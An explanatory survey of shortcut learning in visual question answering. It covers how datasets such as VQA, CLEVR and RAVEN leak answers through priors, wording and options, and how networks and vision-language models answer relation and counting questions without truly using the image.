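# Shortcuts in visual question answering: counting and pooling in place of reasoning about relations

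## Visual question answering and what makes a solution a shortcut

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" or "What is just under the tree?" The answer is usually a word or two. Short answers are easy to score, which helped make VQA a common measure of how well machines connect vision with language.

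The marks can mislead, though, because a network can often reach the right answer by a rule that leaves out some of the steps the question calls for. Such a rule, called a *shortcut*, works on the data at hand and fails when the data change. In *relation questions*, whose answers depend on how objects stand to one another (left of, same colour as, more than), the relation is an obvious step to leave out, and a network that ignores it may still be right much of the time.

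Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, gave the task its usual form. They asked online workers to write questions that would stump an imaginary "smart robot" but that any person could answer from the image, and collected about 760,000 of them for roughly 250,000 photographs and clip-art scenes. Ten other people then answered each question. A system's answer earns

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

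where $n$ is the number of people who gave that same answer. If seven people wrote "white", two "tan" and one "off-white", the formula gives "white" full marks, "tan" two thirds and "off-white" one third. People scored 83.3 percent on the photographs by this measure, and the best network in the 2015 paper scored 58.2 percent.

### From image and question to answer

*Visual Question Answering*, a survey by Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), divides a typical system into a vision encoder, a language encoder, a fusion step that combines their outputs, and an answer decoder. The 2015 network is the simplest version. A convolutional network, already trained to classify photographs, turned the whole image into one list of 4,096 numbers (a *feature vector*). An LSTM, a network that processes a sentence word by word, turned the question into a second vector. The system brought both vectors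 to the same length, multiplied them entry by entry and passed the product to a classifier.

That classifier chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers in the dataset, which covered 82.67 percent of all the answers people had given. The network therefore could not answer a question correctly if the answer was not among those 1,000.

One vector for a whole image mixes the pizza with the table and the wall behind it. The usual remedy was *soft attention*, which keeps the regions of the image apart and lets the question decide how much each one contributes. Yang, He and colleagues (2015), in *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering*, cut an image of 448 by 448 pixels into a grid of 14 by 14, or 196 regions, each with its own feature vector. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017) sets out the standard calculation in three steps:

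$$a_i = w\, f([v_i, q]), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the feature vector of region $i$, $q$ is the question vector, and $f$ and $w$ are learned. The first step gives each region a score for how well it matches the question. The second applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The third takes the weighted average of the regions' feature vectors.

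Suppose the question is "What colour is the ball?" and the image has three regions, containing a ball, a cube and bare floor, with scores of 4, 1 and 0. The weights are then 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, and the averaged vector is nearly the same as the ball's, so a classifier can identify the colour from it. The *spread* of attention is how the total weight divides among the regions. It matters for counting because averaging the vectors of two identical balls gives the same vector as one ball.

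Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation, adding the averaged image vector to the question vector and using the sum as the query for a second round. For "what are sitting in the basket on a bicycle", their pictures of the weights show a first round spread over the bicycle, the basket and the dogs, and a second round concentrated on the dogs. They describe this as multi-step reasoning. The pictures fit that description, but a network could put its weight on the dogs without having worked out which objects are in the basket. On DAQUAR-ALL, a dataset of mostly indoor scenes, the second round raised accuracy only slightly, from 28.9 to 29.3 percent with one question encoder and from 29.2 to 29.3 percent with another.

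A grid divides an image without regard to the outlines of objects. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) replaced the grid with *object proposals*, which are boxes that a detector draws around possible objects, and represented the contents of each box with one feature vector. The attention step still took a weighted average, now over boxes, and the system still chose its answer from a fixed set of candidates. It won the 2017 VQA Challenge, scoring 70.3 percent on the second version of the VQA dataset.

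Current systems are mostly *vision-language models* (VLMs), large language models that also take images as input. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, describe the common design. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into feature vectors, and a small connector network converts those into *visual tokens*, vectors of the kind the language model already uses for pieces of words. Visual tokens and question tokens enter the language model in one stream, and the model generates the answer as text, one token at a time:

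$$P(y_0, \dots, y_n \mid v, x) = \prod_{i=0}^{n} P(y_i \mid v, x, y_0, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

with $v$ for the visual tokens, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the answer. In their model, an image of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches, which the connector merges in blocks of four into 256 visual tokens. That is not so far from the 196 regions of 2015. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same merging in blocks of four. Designs do vary: Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) includes a 12-billion-parameter model with no vision encoder at all, which feeds raw patches into the language model through a single matrix multiplication. The Gemma 4 models can also write out a reasoning trace before they answer.

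A VLM can learn shortcuts even though, unlike the classifier, it does not choose from a fixed list of answers. Training on example answers still rewards the right word regardless of how it was computed, and a VLM starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about which answers usually go with which questions. A reasoning trace gives a reader some steps to check, but a trace that looks sound does not prove that the answer came from those steps.

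### CLEVR, a world with known answers

With photographs, it is hard to tell why a network got a question right or wrong. It may have failed to recognise an object, miscounted, or guessed well from general knowledge. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) removes much of this uncertainty with a dataset of 100,000 computer-rendered images and 999,968 automatically generated questions. Each image contains everything needed to answer its questions.

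Each scene contains three to ten objects. An object is a cube, a sphere or a cylinder, small or large, in shiny metal or matte rubber, and in one of eight colours, which makes 96 possible kinds. The four spatial relations between objects are left, right, in front and behind, and they are defined more strictly than in everyday English. Johnson and colleagues project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground, and one object is behind another if it lies further along that direction, even if it is far off to one side. *Same-attribute* relations link objects that share a size, colour, material or shape. For example, "the same colour as the small sphere" refers to all the other objects of that colour.

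The generator stores each scene as a *scene graph*, a record of the objects, their attributes and their spatial relations. Each question has a *functional program*, a sequence of basic operations that computes the answer from that record. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" is

```
query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube,
  relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))
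```

It runs from the inside out. Johnson and colleagues work it through on a scene with a large brown cube at the back, a grey cylinder in the middle and a small brown cube in front:

| Operation | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `scene` | returns every object | both cubes and the cylinder |
| `filter_shape(cylinder)` | keeps the cylinders | a set holding the grey cylinder |
| `unique` | checks that the set has exactly one member | the grey cylinder |
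| `relate(behind)` | returns everything behind that object | a set holding the large cube |
| `filter_shape(cube)` | keeps the cubes | the same set |
| `unique` | checks again for exactly one member | the large cube |
| `query_color` | returns the colour | brown |

Other operations count a set, check whether it is empty, combine two sets, or compare two numbers or attributes. "How many red things are there?" needs only `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`.

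Johnson and colleagues wrote 90 *question families* to produce questions in bulk. Each family has one program template and, on average, four ways of wording it, with blanks for details such as colours, shapes and relations. The generator picks a family, fills in the blanks to suit a scene and runs the program to get the answer. Most ways of filling in the blanks produce bad questions, and the generator rejects two kinds.

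The question "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is *ill-posed* if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, because "the cube" could mean any of them, and the `unique` operation raises an error. The question is *degenerate* if the scene contains only one cube, because a network could ignore the sphere and still answer correctly. Filtering out degenerate questions is therefore a defence against shortcuts.

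The check is a partial defence because it ensures that the relation is needed to identify the object, but not that it is needed to get the right answer. The question about the cube behind the cylinder passes because the scene has two cubes and only the relation tells which one is meant. But both cubes are brown, so "What color is the cube?" would have led to the same answer. Johnson and colleagues call the shortest program that still gives the right answer on an image the *effective question*.

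The generator also balances the answers. If "brown" were the answer to most questions of a certain form, a network could learn to output "brown" for that form and ignore the image. To prevent this, the generator uses rejection sampling, drawing candidate questions and discarding some until the answers within each family are roughly equally frequent. Balancing within families makes sense because the questions in a family share their wording. Counting questions are harder to balance. No scene has more than ten objects, and a counting question usually covers only some of them, so high numbers are rare. For these questions, the generator makes the answer frequencies more even but not equal, so some guesses are still more likely to be right than others.

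Johnson and colleagues warn against treating a high CLEVR score as a goal in itself, since someone could hand-write a program that works only in CLEVR's small world. The dataset is useful for diagnosis because every question comes with an exact statement of what its answer depends on.

### Shortcut, error, or just a quick method

The standard account of shortcuts is *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer matched the category, because it had learned the objects' positions instead of their shapes.

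At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data favours shape over the other two. All three rules would also pass a test on *in-distribution* data, meaning data with the same statistics as the training set, so telling them apart takes *out-of-distribution* data, whose statistics differ. Passing the in-distribution test distinguishes a shortcut from ordinary overfitting, where a rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind.

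A shortcut also differs from an error, which is a wrong answer to a particular question and can come from a blurry edge or a miscount by a network whose general method is sound. A shortcut is a method, and it may give mostly correct answers on familiar data, so it can go unnoticed in a network with an excellent score.

A method that saves effort is a shortcut only if it gives the wrong answer in some possible scene. Counting all the red things is the right way to answer "How many red things are there?", but it is a shortcut for "How many red things are left of the cube?" If a scene has three red spheres, all to the left of a blue cube, the answer to both questions is 3, and counting all the red things gets both right. If one sphere is moved to the other side of the cube, the answer to the second question becomes 2, but the method still gives 3. For "Are there any red things left of the cube?",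 a system can save effort by stopping its search once it finds one. This is not a shortcut, because the answer will be right in every possible scene.

Attempts to put this into a formula have not settled the matter, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers one candidate. It splits the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part, with $y$ as the correct output, and requires that

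$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\text{train}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\text{deploy}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in use it carries none. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part. This definition suits problems where the core features are incomplete or noisy, but taken literally it excludes the stars and moons example. Shape alone determines the category there, so position adds no information even in training and would not count as spurious. CLEVR has the same difficulty because the scene and the question together determine the answer. The red spheres example also fits badly because redness is part of what the question is about, and the procedure's flaw is that it leaves out a step. For VQA, it seems better to define shortcuts as Geirhos and colleagues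 do, by the rule and where it fails.

We can therefore test for a suspected rule by breaking the regularity it depends on and checking whether the answers stay right. This test is older than neural networks. CLEVR is pronounced "clever" in honour of Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reacting to slight, involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps reached the right number. Hans gave 50 correct answers out of 56 when he could see the questioner, but only 2 out of 35 when he could not. He could answer correctly without arithmetic by stopping when the questioner relaxed, as long as the questioner was in view and knew the answer.

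Geirhos and colleagues caution, based on cases like this one, that a system should not be credited with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result equally well. The burden of proof is then on whoever claims the ability. This rule does not establish that the system uses a shortcut, and they say that networks may well acquire such abilities.

Each test also catches only the rules that depend on the regularity it breaks. Shuffling the positions of the stars and moons exposes a network that relies on position, but a network that counts white pixels would still pass until someone varied the sizes. The changed example must still have a definite right answer, or a failure on it means little. A person may have to look at a changed photograph again to determine that answer. In CLEVR, a researcher can move the sphere, update the scene graph and rerun the program, which returns 2.

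## Answering without the image: frequent answers, telling wording and giveaway options

The most direct way to test whether a question needs its image is to remove the image. A model's score when given only the question and any answer options is called its *blind score*. If that score is well above chance, the model must be getting information about the answers from something other than the image. This could be how common each answer is, how the question is worded, what the options look like, or what the model already knows about the world. A high blind score shows only that a shortcut is available, not that a model given the image uses it.

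### Frequent answers

People who write questions while looking at a photograph tend to ask about what is in it, so in the original VQA dataset the answer to questions starting "Is there a clock" is "yes" 98 percent of the time. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) lists more of these *answer priors*, or how often each answer occurs for a given kind of question. "Tennis" is right for 41 percent of questions starting "What sport is", and "2" for 39 percent of those starting "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that starts "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scores 87 percent.

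Making "yes" and "no" equally common across the whole dataset would not solve this. If each question has one right answer, the best possible blind score is

$$\sum_q P(q)\, \max_a P(a \mid q)$$

where $P(q)$ is how often a wording $q$ occurs and $P(a \mid q)$ is how often $a$ is the right answer to it. Take a test made up half of "Is there a clock" questions and half of "Is the man standing" questions, for which the answer is "no" 69 percent of the time. Always answering "yes" gets at most 64.5 percent. Answering "yes" to the clocks and "no" to the men gets 83.5 percent, still without a glance at an image. What counts is how lopsided the answers are for each wording.

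To measure how much a network could gain this way, Goyal and colleagues trained an LSTM on the questions alone. On the original dataset it scored 48.21 percent, compared with 27.38 percent for always answering "yes". Nearly the same network scored 54.40 percent when it was also given the image, about six points more.

They then built a second version of the dataset, VQA v2, which pairs most questions with two similar images that have different answers. The question-only network still scored 44.26 percent on its test set. The breakdown is more telling than the total:

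| Network, VQA v2 test set | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 67.01 | 31.55 | 27.37 |
| Question and image | 73.46 | 35.18 | 41.83 |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge | 78.82 | 38.28 | 53.36 |

On questions answered with a number, which are mostly counting questions, seeing the image raised the simpler network's score by less than four points and the challenge winner's by less than seven. A published score of 38 percent on counting could reflect hardly any ability to count if a model without the image scores 32 percent. Counts are also skewed in VSI-Bench, a recent benchmark of spatial questions about videos.

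### Wording that predicts the answer

Johnson and colleagues tried to keep answer priors out of CLEVR by balancing the answers within each question family, and this worked for questions about an object's attributes. Their question-only LSTM correctly answered about 12.5 percent of colour questions and about 33.3 percent of shape questions, the same as guessing among eight colours or three shapes.

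On two other kinds of question, the network did better than it could have by always giving the most common answer. It got 60 percent on existence questions, such as "Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing?", although "yes" and "no" were equally common. It got 42 percent on counting questions, where always giving the most common count gets 35 percent because the generator could not make the counts equally frequent. The extra ten points on existence questions and seven on counting must come from the wording, because the network was given only the question.

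The length of the description is the likely cause, because each extra adjective rules out objects. Suppose a scene has seven objects, each with its attributes drawn at random. If a description fits any one object with probability $p$, the expected number of matches is $7p$, and the chance of at least one match is $1-(1-p)^7$.

| Description | $p$ | Expected number | Chance that the answer to "Are there any?" is "yes" |
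|---|---|---|---|
| cubes | 1/3 | 2.33 | 94% |
| red cubes | 1/24 | 0.29 | 26% |
| large red cubes | 1/48 | 0.15 | 14% |
| large red metal cubes | 1/96 | 0.07 | 7% |

Balancing answers within a family does not remove the pattern, because blanks in a template can stay empty, so one family produces both short and long descriptions. In a family where half the questions ask about cubes and half about large red cubes, "yes" might be right for 94 percent of the first half and 14 percent of the second. That is 54 percent overall, so the family looks almost balanced, but a network that answers "yes" to the short questions and "no" to the long ones would be right 90 percent of the time.

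The leak in CLEVR is much smaller than in this toy family, and Johnson and colleagues suggest length as a possible explanation but did not measure its effect. Their results on comparison questions fit this explanation. The answers to questions like "Are there fewer cubes than red things?" are balanced, yet the question-only LSTM beat the baseline that always gives the most common answer. It could have done this by comparing the lengths of the two descriptions. Another network received the image but did no better than chance. It averaged the words of the question into one vector, which loses track of which words describe which set.

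Adding image features to the LSTM did not improve its counting on CLEVR. Adding soft attention raised its score to 52 percent, which is respectable with eleven possible answers but only ten points higher than the LSTM scored without the image.

### Options that reveal the answer

In a multiple-choice test, a model can also use clues in the answer options. The best-known case is RAVEN, a set of 70,000 computer-generated puzzles that Zhang, Gao and colleagues released in 2019, modelled on the intelligence test Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels containing simple shapes, with the last panel missing. Rules determine how shape, size, colour and number change along each row, and the solver picks the missing panel from eight options. There is no question text, and the eight visible panels serve as the image. Since the rules are relations between those panels,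 someone who sees only the options should do no better than chance, or 12.5 percent.

To make the wrong options plausible, the generator created each one by changing an attribute of the right answer. In a simplified example with four options, the right answer is a large grey triangle. Each option's score is the sum of how many of the four options have its size, how many have its colour and how many have its shape.

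| Option | Shape | Size | Colour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | triangle | large | grey | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| B | square | large | grey | 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 |
| C | triangle | small | grey | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 |
| D | triangle | large | black | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |

The right answer is the option that most resembles the others, so it can be found without the puzzle by taking the most common value of each attribute. In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the options alone to check whether they could learn this shortcut. A standard image classifier got about 72 percent. CoPINet, a network built to contrast the options, got about 94 percent, slightly more than the 91 percent it had scored with the whole puzzle.

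Their repaired version, I-RAVEN, starts with the correct panel and doubles the set of options three times. Each round copies every panel in the set and alters a new attribute in the copies, so three rounds give eight options. Two rounds on the example, altering shape and then size, give a large triangle, a large square, a small triangle and a small square, all grey. Every option scores 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so the vote is a tie. Trained on I-RAVEN's options alone, the same two networks fell to between 12 and 14 percent.

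Benny, Pekar and Wolf (2021), in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, repaired the puzzles differently. In their version, RAVEN-FAIR, the generator makes each new wrong option by altering any option already in the set, right or wrong. Starting from the correct answer, the large grey triangle, it might make a large grey square, then from that a small grey square, and from that a small black square. The four options then score 6, 8, 8 and 6, so voting would pick a wrong option. This happens only in some draws. The correct answer is in the set from the start, so on average the generator alters it more often than any other option, and it can keep a slight edge in the scores, a weakness that I-RAVEN's splitting does not have.

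### Knowledge that overrides the picture

The shortcuts described so far are *statistical*, meaning that a network learns them from the frequencies in one dataset. A VLM can also use a *knowledge-based* shortcut, a fact about the world that it learned in pretraining. For example, it can learn that dogs have four legs without seeing any questions from a benchmark.

On ordinary pictures, it is hard to tell whether a model is relying on answer frequencies in its training data or on general knowledge. *RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to link the words "what", "color" and "bananas" directly to "yellow", which is easier than finding the banana and checking. "Yellow" is the most common answer in the training data, but it is also true of most bananas. If the training pictures had contained mostly green bananas, a model relying on answer frequencies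 would answer "green", while one relying on general knowledge would still answer "yellow". Test sets such as VQA-CP, which have different answer frequencies from the training data, are designed to expose the first shortcut. Exposing the second requires pictures that contradict general knowledge.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made such pictures for *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They had an image generator add a leg to 91 animals, giving three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and they altered the logos of car and shoe brands. They used code to add or remove a star or stripe on flags and a row or column on game boards, and they removed or replaced one piece on chessboards. People checked the generated images and threw out the doubtful ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

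Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images they averaged 17.05 percent, and 75.70 percent of their answers would have been right for the familiar original. Accuracy on the altered animal images was 2.12 percent.

Two of the seven categories raise the average to 17 percent; without them it is about 9 percent. One consists of yes/no questions about optical illusions, half of them in their original form. The models scored about 51 percent in this category, no better than chance. The other consists of grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so no model could know them from pretraining, yet more than half of the wrong answers followed the surrounding pattern. This looks like a third kind of shortcut, taken from the rest of the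 picture.

Two results suggest that knowledge is getting in the way, and that the models aren't just bad at counting. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, showed open models synthetic pictures of plain shapes. With fewer than ten objects, most of the models were off by less than 10 percent of the true count on average. A model that was one off on every picture of five objects would be off by 20 percent. The legs are also evidently visible, since Moondream, a model with only 2 billion parameters but trained specifically to count, got 74 percent on the same altered animals.

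Vo and colleagues also tested whether information about the extra leg is lost before it reaches the language model. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a network's internal state, on the output of the vision encoder in a small open VLM. The probe told four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26 percent of the time. The full VLM was right 49.71 percent of the time and answered "4" for nearly every five-legged animal. This suggests that the language model receives the information but doesn't use it. However, every five-legged picture had been edited to add the leg, so the probe may have learned a shortcut too, by detecting traces of editing.

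Models answer more accurately when the cue that identifies the subject is weaker. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, which for animals meant cropping to the legs, average accuracy rose by 21 points and the share of familiar answers fell from 76 to 35 percent. Printing the subject's name on the image lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Telling the models not to assume anything from prior knowledge raised accuracy by less than two points.

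### The same test on newer models

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and tidier version of the experiment. They made 554 pairs of images that differ in one countable part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four, and kept most of the counts small so that counting itself would not be hard. Their multiple-choice questions avoid RAVEN's mistake by balancing the wrong options around both the usual count and the altered one. People saw each image for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 97.5 percent of the altered images.

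*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tests slightly older models on counting and several other kinds of question. The table shows its counting results beside those of Vo and colleagues, whose averages include the illusions and the grids. All figures are percentages.

| Source | Models | Right, ordinary images | Right, altered images | Usual answer, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | average of 5 | 100 | 17.1 | 75.7 |
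| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1 | 19.5 | 73.7 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | average of 16 | 91.6 | 49.5 | 39.1 |

The higher figure in the last row does not measure progress, because the pictures differ from study to study. The question format does not explain it either, since the models averaged 46.8 percent when they had to supply the number themselves. The same kind of error does appear across the studies. In the last row, 77 percent of the wrong answers are exactly the usual count, whereas poor counting would spread the wrong answers over different numbers.

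The 16 models include GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary images, 96.9 percent, but got 47.5 percent on the altered ones, behind the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1). Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with reasoning switched off. When they switched it on for four open models, accuracy on the altered images rose by only 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues found more uneven results with GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. It got 85 percent on the altered chessboards and 5 percent on the altered animals.

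In one of the controls in *CounterCount*, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were recognising the parrot in the picture and answering from what they knew about parrots, rather than reacting to the name. A blind test can miss this shortcut because it does use the image, though not the part that matters. The models wrongly gave the usual count 64 to 67 percent of the time when an edit removed a part from the image, and 22 to 36 percent of the time when it added one.

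Image generators also seem to default to familiar counts, which makes these test sets laborious to build. Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi logo with five rings and often got four. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), only 110 of 302 generated pictures with altered counts (36 percent) were usable, compared with 90 percent of those with altered shapes. Some were rejected only because they were ambiguous or badly drawn.

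### Blank images and confident answers

Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *CHIMERA*, tried to measure different shortcuts separately in 15 open VLMs, using multiple-choice questions about diagrams from Wikipedia. They estimate that memorised images account for about 2 percent, recalled knowledge for about 5 percent, and cues in the wording of the questions and options (the "Clever Hans shortcut") for about 15 percent.

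The last estimate comes from a test in which Chi and colleagues replaced diagrams with blank images. The questions were only about what the diagram showed, so general knowledge should have been of little help, and guessing among the four options would score 25 percent. Many models did clearly better, and some came close to their scores with the diagram. Chi and colleagues had already used another model, Gemini, to remove questions answerable without the image, so filtering with one model evidently leaves cues that others can use.

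Chi and colleagues have weaker evidence that the models relied on recalled knowledge. The models scored 80.6 percent on recognising what is in a diagram but 85.7 to 87.7 percent on supposedly harder questions about relations, background knowledge and reasoning, and Chi and colleagues infer that the models used recalled knowledge to answer the harder questions. But the models also scored lowest on recognition questions, at 89.5 percent against 90.1 to 92.9 percent on the others, when they read the diagram's content as plain sentences and had nothing to recognise. Some of the difference is probably because the other questions were easier.

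Larger commercial models also do well without images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models the questions from six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, without the images and did not mention that anything was missing. On average the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal accuracy. That ratio somewhat overstates how well they do without images, because it includes lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model that scores 60 percent with images and guesses at random without them would keep 42 percent of its accuracy, but that is still too little to explain the 70 to 80 percent these models kept.

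The models often described the missing picture in detail and reasoned from the description, and Asadi and colleagues could not tell these reasoning traces from ones based on a real image. When told that there was no image and asked to guess, GPT-5.1 did markedly worse. Anyone who screens a benchmark by asking a model to guess will therefore let through questions that the same model can answer without the picture when it behaves as if it had one.

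A blind score of this kind reflects both medical or general knowledge and quirks of the test, and the two can't be cleanly separated for the commercial models. Asadi and colleagues came closer to separating them by training a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. The model had 3 billion parameters and was released a year before the benchmark. On the held-out test questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. A model that size is unlikely to contain more medical knowledge than radiologists have, so its lead most likely comes from patterns in how the questions and options were written.

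## Answering by object class or image position instead of by relation

A network can recognise all the objects in an image and still answer without using the relation between them. Asked "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?", it might output the colour of any cube it finds, or of whichever cube is near the back of the scene. A blind test, which withholds the image, can't detect either shortcut because both depend on the image.

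### Any cube will do

In Johnson and colleagues' scene with a grey cylinder between two brown cubes, either cube gives the right answer. The effective question is the shortest program that still gives that answer. To find it, they work outwards from the innermost operation, each time replacing an operation's input with `scene()`, the set of all objects. Then they run the remaining program and compare its answer with the original.

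A shortened program may refer to several objects where the original referred to one, so some operations have to work differently. `unique` no longer raises an error and simply passes its set along, `relate(behind)` returns everything that is behind at least one of the objects it receives, and `query_color` returns every colour it finds. For the two brown cubes, this gives:

| What is left of the question | Operations | Objects that reach `query_color` | Result |
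|---|---|---|---|
| the cube behind the cylinder | 7 | the large cube | brown |
| the cube behind something, without `filter_shape(cylinder)` | 6 | the large cube | brown |
| the same, without the inner `unique` | 5 | the large cube | brown |
| the cube | 4 | both cubes | brown |
| the thing | 3 | both cubes and the cylinder | brown and grey |

Only the last cut changes the result, so the effective question is "What color is the cube?" and the relation has dropped out.

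How often would a network get away with ignoring the relation? Here is a rough estimate, which does not come from the CLEVR paper. Suppose a scene has two cubes, their attributes are independent, and all values are equally likely. A network that picks a cube at random gets the right one half the time. The other half of the time, it is still right if the two cubes happen to match. With $k$ possible values, its accuracy is

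$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{k}$$

Picking any cube gives the right answer 75 percent of the time for material, which has two values, and about 56 percent of the time for colour, which has eight. Guessing at random would give 50 and 12.5 percent. Across CLEVR's four attributes, picking any cube averages about 68 percent.

Johnson and colleagues plotted their networks' accuracy on attribute questions against the length of the program. Accuracy did not clearly depend on full length, which runs up to 20 operations, but every network made more mistakes as effective length increased. We would expect this from networks that skip steps, but also from networks that try every step and sometimes fail, since a network that picks the wrong cube still gives the right color if both cubes are brown.

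### In front of the sphere, or in the front half of the image

The best network in the CLEVR paper, an LSTM with soft attention, scored 93 percent on attribute questions with one spatial relation. It must have used position somehow, because just picking an object of the right class would score about 68 percent at best. CLEVR rejects a question if only one object fits the description without the relation, so there are always at least two candidates.

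A network can answer some questions about relations without comparing the objects' positions. In one example from Johnson and colleagues, the question is what material a purple cube in front of a yellow metal sphere is made of. Only one purple cube is in the lower half of the image, so a network can find it by looking there and ignore the sphere. Johnson and colleagues call this *absolute* spatial reasoning. To detect it, they change the `relate` operation in the question's program so that it ignores the object it receives and returns everything in the matching half of the image. If the program still gives the same answer, the question needs only absolute position.

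When Johnson and colleagues left such questions out, the attention network did significantly worse on attribute questions. On counting questions with spatial relations, no network beat the LSTM that had no access to the image, and on existence questions, none did better than always giving the most common answer. They conclude that the networks had not learned what the spatial relations mean. The drop on attribute questions is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the remaining questions tend to involve objects in the same half of the image. Those objects are closer together, so even a network that compared positions would probably make more mistakes on these questions.

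A network can still score well using only the halves of the image. Suppose a question asks about the cube left of the sphere, there are two cubes, and each object is equally likely to be in either half, independently of the others. Exactly one cube is left of the sphere, so the sphere is between the cubes. Looking in the left half then finds the correct cube unless all three objects are in the same half, which happens a quarter of the time. If the network guesses in those cases, it picks the correct cube 87.5 percent of the time. Its accuracy rises to about 92 percent because the wrong cube sometimes shares the property the question asks about. This is close to the attention network's 93 percent. The agreement may be a coincidence, since real CLEVR scenes are messier, but a score of 93 percent does not prove that a network has learned what "left of" means.

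An even better rule, which the test with halves would not catch, is to pick the leftmost cube. If exactly one cube is left of the sphere, it must be the leftmost, so a network could answer every question of this form without finding the sphere. Strictly speaking, the rule is not a shortcut for these questions, because it is never wrong. It becomes one if the question is whether any cubes are left of the sphere, or how many, since the answer then depends on the sphere's position. The attention network probably had not mastered this rule either, or leaving out the absolute questions would not have hurt its performance.

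Position doesn't help with same-attribute relations, as in "What size is the cylinder that is the same colour as the small sphere?" On attribute questions with one such relation, the attention network scored 78 percent, compared with 93 percent on those with one spatial relation. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the network lacked the memory to store the sphere's colour while finding the cylinder. Another possible reason is that the network could use position as a shortcut on the spatial questions. Adding a second spatial relation lowered its score only to 92 percent, which is odd if it was working through the relations one after the other.

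Questions that compare two objects directly, such as "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", are even harder to answer with a shortcut, because "yes" and "no" are equally common and the wording contains no clue to the answer. All the networks scored about 50 percent, partly because of how they were trained. When Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017) retrained the attention network with better settings in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, it scored 75.4 percent on these questions.

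### Relation questions that are really counts

Some questions look relational but can be answered correctly without comparing any two objects. Santoro and colleagues made a small dataset, Sort-of-CLEVR, to separate relational questions from the rest. Each of its 10,000 images has six objects, each a different colour and either a square or a circle. The non-relational questions ask what shape an object is or which half of the image it is in. The relational questions ask for the shape of the object nearest to or furthest from a given object, such as the green one, or how many objects have the same shape as it. The network receives each question as an 11-bit string, so it doesn't have to parse language.

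A convolutional network followed by fully connected layers scored above 94 percent on the non-relational questions but only 63 percent on the relational ones. On nearest and furthest questions it scored 52.3 percent, about the same as guessing between square and circle. If the three relational types are equally common, it must have scored about 84 percent on the counting questions. With a Relation Network, a module that processes every pair of objects, accuracy on the relational questions also rose above 94 percent.

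The counts are easier because they need only running totals. Suppose the image has four circles, one of them green, and two squares. To count the objects with the same shape as the green one, a model can add one to the total for each object's shape and note that the green object is a circle. The answer is the total for circles, 4, which includes the green object itself. Each object's contribution depends only on that object and the question.

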